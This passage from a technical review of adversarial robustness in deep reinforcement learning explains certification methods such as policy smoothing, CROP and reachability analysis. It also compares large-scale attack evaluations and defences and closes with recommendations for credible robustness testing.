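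If 99% of the steps in a 500-step cart-pole run are certified, five steps have no certificate. If the pole is leaning 11.5 degrees at one of them, a single wrong push can end the run. Even if the run continues, the later certificates no longer apply, because they cover only the states in the original run and the push has moved the cart to different ones. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one failed check can make the resulting guarantee on total reward empty or impractical to compute.

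Zhang and colleagues' bound on the lost return doesn't solve this, because it becomes uninformative if the attacker can switch a deterministic policy's action in even one state.

Action certificates can also be stricter than necessary, because they count harmless changes of action as failures.

Lütjens, Everett and How introduced a different method, CARRL, in 2019. Their agent considers every state consistent with its reading, works out the lowest $Q$ that the network could give each action, and takes the action whose lowest $Q$ is highest. If $Q$ could be anywhere from 40 to 95 for a push to the left and from 60 to 80 for a push to the right, the agent pushes right. But the 60 is only a bound on the network's estimate. As Kumar and colleagues note, such a bound doesn't guarantee the reward the agent will actually receive, which could be lower if the estimate is wrong.

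### Adding noise to every reading

Randomised smoothing, a method first developed for classifiers, gives guarantees without analysing the network's layers. The user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common label. If an attacker's change to the image is small compared with $\sigma$, the distributions of noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily, so the frequency of each label can't differ much between them.

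Policy smoothing applies this idea to an agent by adding fresh noise to each observation before the policy receives it. The proof of the classifier's guarantee does not work if all the observations in a run are treated as one long input. With an image, the attacker chooses the change before the noise is drawn, so every noisy version of the image shifts by the same amount. In a run, the agent's first action reveals something about the first noise draw. The attacker can then raise the second observation if the first noise was positive and lower it if the noise was negative, so the noisy versions of the run no longer all shift in the same direction.

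Researchers who study certificates call an attacker adaptive if, like this one, it reacts to earlier events in the run. Kumar and colleagues prove that the classifier's formula still holds against such an attacker. They first show that the attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because at least one of its possible choices does as much harm as the average. They then work backwards from the end of the run. Once everything before a step is known, the attacker's change at that step is fixed. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only the size of the change matters in the worst case. The attacker could therefore use its remaining budget one step earlier without reducing the worst-case harm. By repeating this argument, they move the whole budget to the first reading, where it shifts a single Gaussian.

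Let $\delta_t$ be the change at step $t$, and let $B$ limit the total:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

If a run succeeds with probability at least $p$ under the smoothing noise alone, then under attack

$$P(\text{success}) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For $p = 0.95$ and $B = \sigma$, this gives $\Phi(1.645 - 1)$, or about 0.74. The table shows other cases, with the second column assuming that the attacker spreads the budget evenly over 100 steps.

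| Total budget | Change per step | Guarantee if $p = 0.95$ | Guarantee if $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | $0.05\sigma$ | 0.87 | 0.995 |
| $\sigma$ | $0.1\sigma$ | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| $2\sigma$ | $0.2\sigma$ | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| $3\sigma$ | $0.3\sigma$ | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The per-step figures apply to the whole observation. An 84 by 84 pixel image has 7,056 values, so a change of $0.1\sigma$ spread evenly over them is only about $0.0012\sigma$ per pixel. An attacker who could change every observation by $\sigma$ would have a total budget of $10\sigma$ over 100 steps, and the guarantee would be practically zero.

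An attack that uses its whole budget on the first reading would work poorly against most real policies, but in some tasks it does exactly as much damage as the formula allows. Kumar and colleagues describe one such task, a one-step game in which the agent receives the reward only if its first noisy reading is below a threshold. Improving the formula therefore requires an assumption about the task or the policy.

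### From success to average return

To certify an average return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability that the return reaches each possible value. In cart-pole, the return is the number of steps survived, so its average is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to each step. Suppose a smoothed agent keeps the pole up for all 200 steps in 95% of runs and for exactly 100 steps in the rest, for an average return of 195. With $B = \sigma$, the agent is still certain to survive the first 100 steps, but the guaranteed probability of reaching each later step falls from 0.95 to 0.74, so the guaranteed average is 174.

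The tester has to estimate these probabilities from sample runs. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs and required 95% confidence for all 200 steps together. With these settings, even if the agent survives a step in every run, its guaranteed probability of surviving that step is only about 0.98 when $B = \sigma$.

They tested the method on cart-pole, Pong, Freeway and a task where a car must climb a hill. On cart-pole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, smoothed agents had a higher guaranteed average return than undefended agents achieved under an actual attack. The attack used its budget only at steps where a wrong action would substantially lower the $Q$ estimate.

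A similar attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the guarantee allows. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee is too loose or the attack too weak. The attack was at an obvious disadvantage because it averaged the network's response over 128 noise samples, while the agent acts on a single draw that the attacker can't predict.

On a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points, the method gave no useful guarantee. The formula has to allow for tasks in which one early mistake affects every later reward, but each point in Pong starts almost afresh. An attacker needs five times the total budget to disrupt each of 25 points as badly as a single point, because the budget is measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Covering that budget would require five times as much noise, but an agent can't tolerate more noise in a long game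 than in a short one.

### CROP and the search over possible runs

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, offer certificates for both actions and rewards. For actions, their agent averages its $Q$ estimates over many noisy copies of the current observation. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The action stays the same for any change smaller than

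$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

$r$ is about $0.51\sigma$ when the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, but only $0.018\sigma$ when they are 0.80 and 0.79. More noise increases $\sigma$ but tends to bring the averages closer together, so the best amount depends on the game. On Freeway, $\sigma$ could be as high as 1.0, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited most agents on Pong. This method works on images, unlike CARRL, which Wu and colleagues consider suitable only for low-dimensional tasks.

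CROP certifies the return in two ways. Global smoothing adds noise to every observation, as policy smoothing does, and treats the whole run as one function. If the attacker can change each of $H$ observations by $\epsilon$, the total change is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$. One bound covers the average return:

$$\text{average under attack} \;\ge\; \text{average without attack} - \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\,\epsilon\sqrt{H}$$

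where $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. For the cart-pole agent that averages 195 out of 200, a total change of $\sigma$ lowers the guarantee by 160, to 35. Applying the formula at each score gave 174 for the same agent and budget.

Wu and colleagues also give a tighter bound on percentiles. The $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as percentile $p'$ without an attack, where

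$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

With a total change of $\sigma$, the median return under attack can't be lower than the 16th percentile without one.

The other method fixes the main weakness of action certificates by following what happens after an action changes. It uses the agent that averages its $Q$ estimates, and it requires an environment without randomness. At every state, the software computes which actions an allowed change could cause. If there is more than one, the run branches, and the software follows each branch to the end. The guarantee is the lowest return on any branch. Ten branching points with two actions each can produce 1,024 runs, and 20 can produce about a million, so the software skips branches that can't change the guarantee and reuses results for states it has already searched.

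Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training methods. RADIAL had the highest guarantees on Freeway, and the SA penalty had the highest on Pong. They also attacked the agents with PGD, and the measured returns never fell below the certified ones. For the search, the two were equal over a wide range of perturbation sizes, which means the measured return there is the true worst case. On Pong, however, the search gave a guarantee above zero only for small perturbations and small amounts of noise. Some agents with the same return under PGD also had very different guarantees, so the measured return alone may not show how much of it is guaranteed.

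CROP's guarantees hold against adaptive attackers, although Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that CROP covers only attackers who aren't adaptive. The objection does apply to CROP's proof for global smoothing, which treats the attacker's changes as a fixed sequence. But the percentile bound and the looser bound on the average both follow from Kumar and colleagues' theorem with $B = \epsilon\sqrt{H}$, so they also hold against adaptive attackers. The search doesn't need that theorem because it includes every action that any allowed reading could cause, however the attacker chooses the reading. The search's guarantee assumes exact averages of $Q$, which the software can only estimate.

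### Other budgets and risk-averse goals

Mu and colleagues certify the average return differently. They bound how far an attack can shift the distribution of runs, under a chosen measure of difference, and find the lowest average return of any distribution within that bound. This is equivalent to a problem with only two unknowns, which standard software solves using 1,000 sample runs. Another 10,000 runs give the guarantee with 99% confidence. On cart-pole, the method took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039 for Kumar and colleagues' method. Mu and colleagues report higher guarantees at larger budgets, especially on Freeway, and argue that theirs are at least as tight in theory.

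The theoretical claim can't hold if both methods have unlimited samples. Kumar and colleagues' one-step game can reproduce any distribution of returns if its reward falls steadily as the first noisy reading rises. An attacker who raises that reading by $B$ then reduces the average return to exactly the value Kumar and colleagues' method guarantees. Mu and colleagues' calculation has to allow for this attack, so it can't guarantee more. The improvement in Mu and colleagues' experiments probably comes from how the two methods allow for sampling error.

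Mu and colleagues also certify budgets that limit the sum of the absolute changes. This adds little because such a limit implies the same limit on the root of the summed squares, which policy smoothing already covers. Their extension to attacks on actions is more useful. In it, the agent deliberately takes some wrong actions at random, and the budget limits how many actions the attacker may change.

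A simplified version of the argument shows why the random mistakes help. If a cart-pole agent pushes the wrong way at 10% of steps, any push that an attacker forces would have happened by chance at least 10% of the time. One forced push can therefore make failure at most 10 times as likely, and two at most 100 times as likely. If the agent fails in 0.1% of runs without an attack, it fails in at most 10% with two forced pushes. With three, the bound reaches 100%, which guarantees nothing. The agent also has to perform well despite its own mistakes.

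An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend Mu and colleagues' calculation to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta J}\right], \qquad \beta < 0$$

where $J$ is the return. For small $\beta$, this is roughly the average plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so a negative $\beta$ penalises unpredictable returns. Take a task that pays 100 for success and 0 for failure, with $\beta = -0.02$. When an attack reduces the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.74, the average falls from 95 to 74, but the risk-averse value falls from 86 to 51.

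Li and colleagues also found that training with some risk aversion usually raised the guarantees, even the guarantees on average total reward. They explain this with a simulated machine that wears out. A risk-averse agent repairs it earlier, so a wrong reading of the wear is less likely to change the decision. Too much risk aversion lowered the guarantees again, because the agent repaired the machine too early.

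Their derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first reading. Kumar and colleagues' theorem justifies this assumption when the budget limits the sum of the squared changes or the sum of the absolute changes. The framework is also meant to cover other limits, for which the assumption can fail. For example, if the budget limits the fourth root of the summed fourth powers, an attacker who spreads its changes over 100 steps can reach a root of summed squares 3.2 times as large as an attacker who makes one change at the start. Li and colleagues report no returns under an actual attack, so it is unclear how close their guarantees are to the true worst case.

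### Calculating every state the machine can reach

Smoothing needs only sample runs. A designer who also has equations for the machine can calculate every state that the controller and machine together could reach, which is called reachability analysis. The one-state system from the section on feedback shows how it works. With a gain of 0.4 and sensor errors of up to 0.1, a machine that is at most $r$ from its target will be at most

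$$0.8\,r + 0.04$$

from it after the next step. If $r$ is 0.2, the result is also 0.2, so a machine that starts within 0.2 of its target can never leave that range. This holds for any number of steps and for any attacker within the budget, adaptive or not. It also needs no added noise and has no sampling error.

A neural controller has no constant gain, so the software has to bound the commands the network could give over each range of readings. If it bounds the machine's growth and the command separately, the 0.8 in the example becomes 1.6, for the same reason as in the tracking bound for robots that follow instructions. If the deviation starts at zero, this looser bound reaches 7.3 after ten steps, when the true deviation can be at most 0.18.

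The software can avoid much of this error by dividing the states into small cells and checking each one. With 100 cells per state variable, the one-variable system needs 100 cells, the four-variable cart-pole needs 100 million, and a robot with 12 variables would need $10^{24}$. Methods that track how the command depends on the state need fewer cells, but the problem still grows quickly with the number of variables. The 2019 verification work on a cart-pole network, mentioned in the first section, covered only four variables. If the controller uses a camera, the designer also needs a model of what the camera would show in every state.

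The proof holds only if the equations describe the real machine accurately. If the machine's deviation grows by 25% per step instead of 20%, a constant sensor error can push it 0.27 from the target, outside the proven range. The designer can allow for this by assuming that growth is between 15% and 25%, which raises the proven limit to 0.27. But if growth could be as high as 40%, the loop might no longer shrink existing deviations, and the sensor error could add another 0.04 at every step, so no limit could be proven.

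### Patches, opponents and instructions

A patch changes few pixels, but it changes them too much for smoothing to give a useful guarantee. A patch covering 3.5% of an 84 by 84 image contains about 247 pixels. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, turning them all from black to white in a single frame is a change of 15.7 in $\ell_2$ norm. To guarantee that a 95% chance of success stays above 74% after this change, $\sigma$ would have to be 15.7, and that much noise would completely hide the image.

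An opponent such as the blocker that lay on the ground in front of the simulated runner doesn't alter any readings, so the attacker's change $\delta_t$ is zero at every step. A certificate against false readings can therefore remain valid while the agent loses every game. Reachability analysis could include an opponent if the designer could describe everything it might do, but an analysis that assumes small pushes wouldn't cover an opponent that can make any legal move.

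Changed instructions need a different kind of budget, because Gaussian noise can't be added to letters. A designer could try to check every permitted edit. A command of 30 letters has 750 versions with one letter replaced and about 270,000 with two. The altered instructions that redirected robots typically changed between two and five characters. The designer would also have to check each version in every state the robot could reach while following it.

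## How measured robustness depends on the strength of the test

When no useful certificate is available, designers attack a policy and report the lowest return that any attacker caused. Apart from sampling error, that figure is only an upper bound on the true worst-case return:

$$\min_{\text{possible } \nu} J_\nu \;\le\; \min_{\text{tried } \nu} J_\nu$$

Here $J_\nu$ is the expected return under attacker $\nu$. Trying more attackers can lower the right-hand side but never raise it.

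The bound can leave an agent's worst-case score very uncertain. One of the Pong agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with their SA penalty kept a perfect score of 21 under a ten-step PGD attack, but its action certification rate was zero. Given those two results, its true worst-case score could be anywhere from 21 down to −21.

### 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues ran a much larger test than the earlier ones they cite, which used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. They used eight training methods on three simulated robots to produce 24 agents, then trained 2,328 attackers against each agent: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust Sarsa. The attackers covered 776 combinations of settings, each with three random seeds. They evaluated each attack over 1,000 runs. Testing took about 1,382 CPU-hours per agent, or about 33,000 for all 24.

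The table shows selected results, including the best method for each robot. The worst return is the lowest across the three kinds of attack, and the last column gives the standard deviation between runs under that attack.

| Robot | Method | Normal return | Worst return | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 162 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 | 4,397 | 67 |
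| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA (best) | 4,983 | 4,802 | 93 |
| Hopper | SA | 3,555 | 1,129 | 917 |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial (best) | 2,617 | 1,487 | 314 |
| Walker2d | SA | 6,129 | 401 | 2,097 |
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL + SA | 4,800 | 4,444 | 842 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial (best) | 5,585 | 4,644 | 1,333 |

Agents with high normal returns were not necessarily robust. On Walker2d, the two agents with the highest normal returns, one trained with WocaR-RL and the other with the SA penalty, had the two lowest returns under attack.

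No single kind of attack was enough to measure every agent's robustness. Robust Sarsa did the most damage to 13 of the 24 agents, SA-RL to eight and PA-AD to three. This is surprising, because in theory the best SA-RL or PA-AD attacker is at least as strong as any Robust Sarsa attacker. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but Robust Sarsa cut the RADIAL agent on Walker2d to 543, while the best of the 1,896 learned attackers only cut it to 792. A stronger attack than the learned ones therefore existed, and these results can't show how often there was an attack stronger than all three kinds found.

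The "worst" returns also exclude the worst runs, because they are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of runs and average the rest. An agent that scored 5,000 in 80% of its runs and 0 in the others would have an interquartile mean of 5,000, an ordinary mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000. RaC-Radial scored 4,849 on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa, with a standard deviation of 2,002, so the agent may well have failed badly in a substantial minority of runs.

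Andam and colleagues compared their own RaC methods with competing methods that they also trained. For each method, they first kept agents with good normal returns, then dropped those that did poorly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They ran the full test on the remaining agents and reported the best one. Choosing the best of several agents makes a method look better than its typical training run, and the advantage grows with the number of candidates. The RaC methods had at least twice as many training settings to choose from as the SA penalty and RADIAL.

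For example, the winning RaC-SA agent on HalfCheetah was trained to tolerate a 50% loss under attack. With a tolerance of 20%, which gave the most consistent results overall, the Robust Sarsa attack alone cut RaC-SA's return to 4,435, below the 4,614 that RADIAL with the SA penalty kept in the full test. The benefit of adding the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR-RL is much better supported than the ranking of the top methods, because it held throughout the test and was often thousands of points.

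### The same method in three papers

The SA penalty has now been through three evaluations on these robots. Each entry below is the normal return followed by the worst return.

| Robot | Zhang and colleagues (2020) | *Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) | Andam and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,704 / 1,224 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,555 / 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 / 2,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 6,129 / 401 |
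| HalfCheetah | not tested | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,903 / 3,796 |

(The 2020 figures are for the version of the penalty that uses convex relaxation.)

The defence's apparent collapse on Walker2d may reflect a change of agent as well as a stronger attack. Andam and colleagues trained new agents with their own settings and selection rule, and their Walker2d agent had a normal return more than a third higher. It may have learned a faster and more fragile way of walking. On HalfCheetah, the return under attack was higher in 2026 than in 2021 despite the larger test, so differences between the agents clearly matter.

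The two older Walker2d results have the same normal return, which suggests that both papers tested the same agent. Yet the worst return in the later paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, is 832 points higher, even though that paper added a stronger type of attack to the test. If the agent was the same, the later test missed a more damaging attack that the earlier one had found.

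Zhang and colleagues published their trained agents, so running the 2,328 attackers on those agents would show how much of the drop from 2,076 to 401 comes from the stronger test.

### How a weak test flatters a policy

A gradient attack fails if the gradient gives no useful direction. Suppose a controller rounds each reading to the nearest multiple of 0.2. A true reading of 0.05 becomes 0, and tiny changes to the reading don't alter the command, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the reading unchanged. The controller looks immune, but an attacker who adds 0.1 gets a reading of 0.15, which the controller rounds to 0.2. Researchers call this gradient masking, and a defence can cause it by accident.

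Running the same attack for more steps won't necessarily reveal that the test is too weak. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on their most robust Atari agents with 50 PGD steps instead of ten and found no further drop in performance. This is good evidence that the search had converged, but the attack aims to change the agent's preferred action, and an attack with a different aim might do more harm.

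Attacks that rely on a critic have a similar weakness, because a poor critic gives the attacker a useless direction. This is why the undefended Walker2d agent kept nearly all of its return under the critic attack but lost 80% of it under Robust Sarsa.

Learned attackers need tuning just as agents do. Suppose each trained attacker has a 1 in 50 chance of finding a policy's worst weakness. A test with 30 independently trained attackers would miss it 55% of the time, and a test with 216 would miss it about 1% of the time. But if every attacker has the same limitation, such as a policy network that can't represent the right attack, training more of them won't help.

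Measured robustness also depends on the agent's own training seed. Because results can vary widely between runs, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents at least 15 times with the same settings and reported the distribution of returns. If a method's worst-case returns average 2,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000 between training runs, the best of ten agents would score about 3,500 on average. Someone training one new agent with the same method should still expect 2,000.

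### When the defence does more harm than the attack

A test can also mislead by leaving out a defence's drawbacks. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present an open-source library for combining policies, attacks and defences, and use it to test defences that alter the readings before they reach the policy. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, on two tasks. In LunarLander the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings, and in Highway it drives in traffic using 25.

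The experiments covered 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with 600 runs each. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the most influential readings. The score is the average return over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the normal return, so 1 means no loss. In the table, "averaging" replaces each reading with the mean of the last three, and "rounding" stores each reading with 4 bits.

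| Agent | Attack | No defence | Averaging | Rounding | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, LunarLander | FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| SAC, LunarLander | PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| DQN, Highway | FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SAC, Highway | PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

On Highway, the attack did not reduce the SAC agent's return, but the averaging defence cut it by almost half. On LunarLander, the same defence recovered a good part of the return SAC lost to the attack. Outlier clipping and the detector made the LunarLander agents perform much worse but slightly helped DQN on Highway. According to the paper's abstract, temporal smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance", but the paper's Highway results contradict this.

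Mohan and colleagues blame the distortion that the defences add to the readings. Delay probably contributes, because an average of the last three readings lags about one step behind a steadily changing value. In the one-state system from the section on feedback, this averaging lowers the upper limit for a stable gain from 2.2 to 1.36. The controller with a gain of 2.1 would then become unstable even without an attacker. Clipping and detection can do similar damage during a fast manoeuvre, when a correct reading may look like an outlier.

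These results show the drawbacks of the defences more reliably than their benefits. The library gives each attack access to the policy but not to the defence, so the attacks couldn't adapt to it. An attacker who knew about the averaging could hold the same error for three steps, and averaging would not reduce it. PGD did less damage than FGSM to the LunarLander DQN agent (0.85 against 0.79), although it is meant to be the stronger attack. By default it takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, and a larger step might have made it stronger.

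The scores also need careful interpretation. An agent that kept its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and fell to zero at 0.05 would still score 0.75. The PPO agent on LunarLander scored up to 1.47 under attack without a defence, but only because it had barely learned the task and small perturbations happened to help. On Highway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence. The simplest explanation is that this agent takes much the same actions whatever it observes, which would make it robust to false readings but also unable to respond to accurate ones.

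### Blur, brightness and rotation

A more basic objection is that small changes to every pixel are the wrong thing to test. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) altered Atari frames in ways that need no knowledge of the policy, by changing brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating, shifting, tilting the perspective and adding compression artefacts. She measured the damage on a scale from 0 (the normal score) to 1 (the lowest score in the game).

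Ordinary policies were very fragile. On BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees caused damage of 0.997, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction caused damage of 0.985. Some of these changes also looked smaller than those made by an optimised attack. On Riverraid, a rotation of 1.8 degrees did slightly more damage than the optimised attack, yet the rotated frame was much closer to the original on a measure designed to match human judgement (0.04 against 0.27).

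Korkmaz then tested agents trained with the SA penalty or RADIAL and concluded that they were less robust to natural changes than ordinary agents. The best evidence comes from varying the strength of each change. When she raised the brightness by 3.1 to 20, the adversarially trained policy's performance collapsed, while the ordinary one's was hardly affected.

Her comparison at fixed strengths is much less clear. She had chosen those strengths for the ordinary policies, and most caused damage of 0.95 or more to all three kinds of agent, leaving little room for the trained agents to do worse. The largest difference favored the agent with the SA penalty. Blurring BankHeist caused it damage of only 0.003, compared with 0.983 for the ordinary agent and 0.985 for the RADIAL agent.

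Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training protects agents against changes to fine detail, the kind the optimised attack mostly makes, but leaves them less robust to coarse changes such as brightness. Her analysis of the images shows that the optimised attack and the coarse changes affect different levels of detail, but it doesn't establish that this caused the trained agents to fail.

Defenders of the penalty can correctly reply that they never promised protection against rotation. For Atari, Zhang and colleagues' set of allowed readings contains only frames in which no pixel has changed by more than 1/255. A one-pixel shift can exceed that limit by turning a white pixel black. In principle, a designer could add small shifts and rotations to the set and train against those. The omission matters in practice because a camera on a real robot is far more likely to be knocked slightly out of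 line than to receive an optimised pattern of noise.

But training against attacks doesn't always weaken an agent in other conditions. The four-legged robot that Shi and colleagues retrained against a learned attacker also became steadier on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. The attacker used disturbances that a walking robot could plausibly encounter, which may be why the benefit carried over. The Atari results are a good reason to test agents separately under natural changes, but not to give up adversarial training.

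### What a credible test would report

A credible report would start with what the attacker may change and whether it knows about the defence. Each defence should be tested with at least one attack that takes it into account. The report should also show how the lowest return fell as the testers added attackers. If it was still falling when they stopped, the true worst case is probably lower. Testing the strongest attack found against one agent on all the others takes little compute and may reveal a weakness that separate searches missed.

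Some simple checks can expose a broken attack. A working attack should defeat an undefended policy, and a many-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one. The agent should fail when the perturbation budget is large enough to hide everything it needs to observe. If the return stays high even then, either the attack doesn't work or the agent isn't using its observations.

A robustness report should give results for the median and worst agents from several training runs with the same settings. If the testers select an agent, they should choose it using one set of attackers and report its return against another. Alongside the average return under attack, they should give a low percentile or the share of runs that ended in failure, because an interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of results and can hide failures. The report should also include the return without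 an attack when the defence is switched on, the results under natural changes such as blur and a misaligned camera, and a certified lower bound if one exists.

Running Andam and colleagues' full test on 15 agents for one method and one robot would take about 21,000 CPU-hours. But a single successful attack shows that an agent is fragile, so testers can first test every agent with a few attackers that need little computation, then run the full search only on the agents that withstand them.
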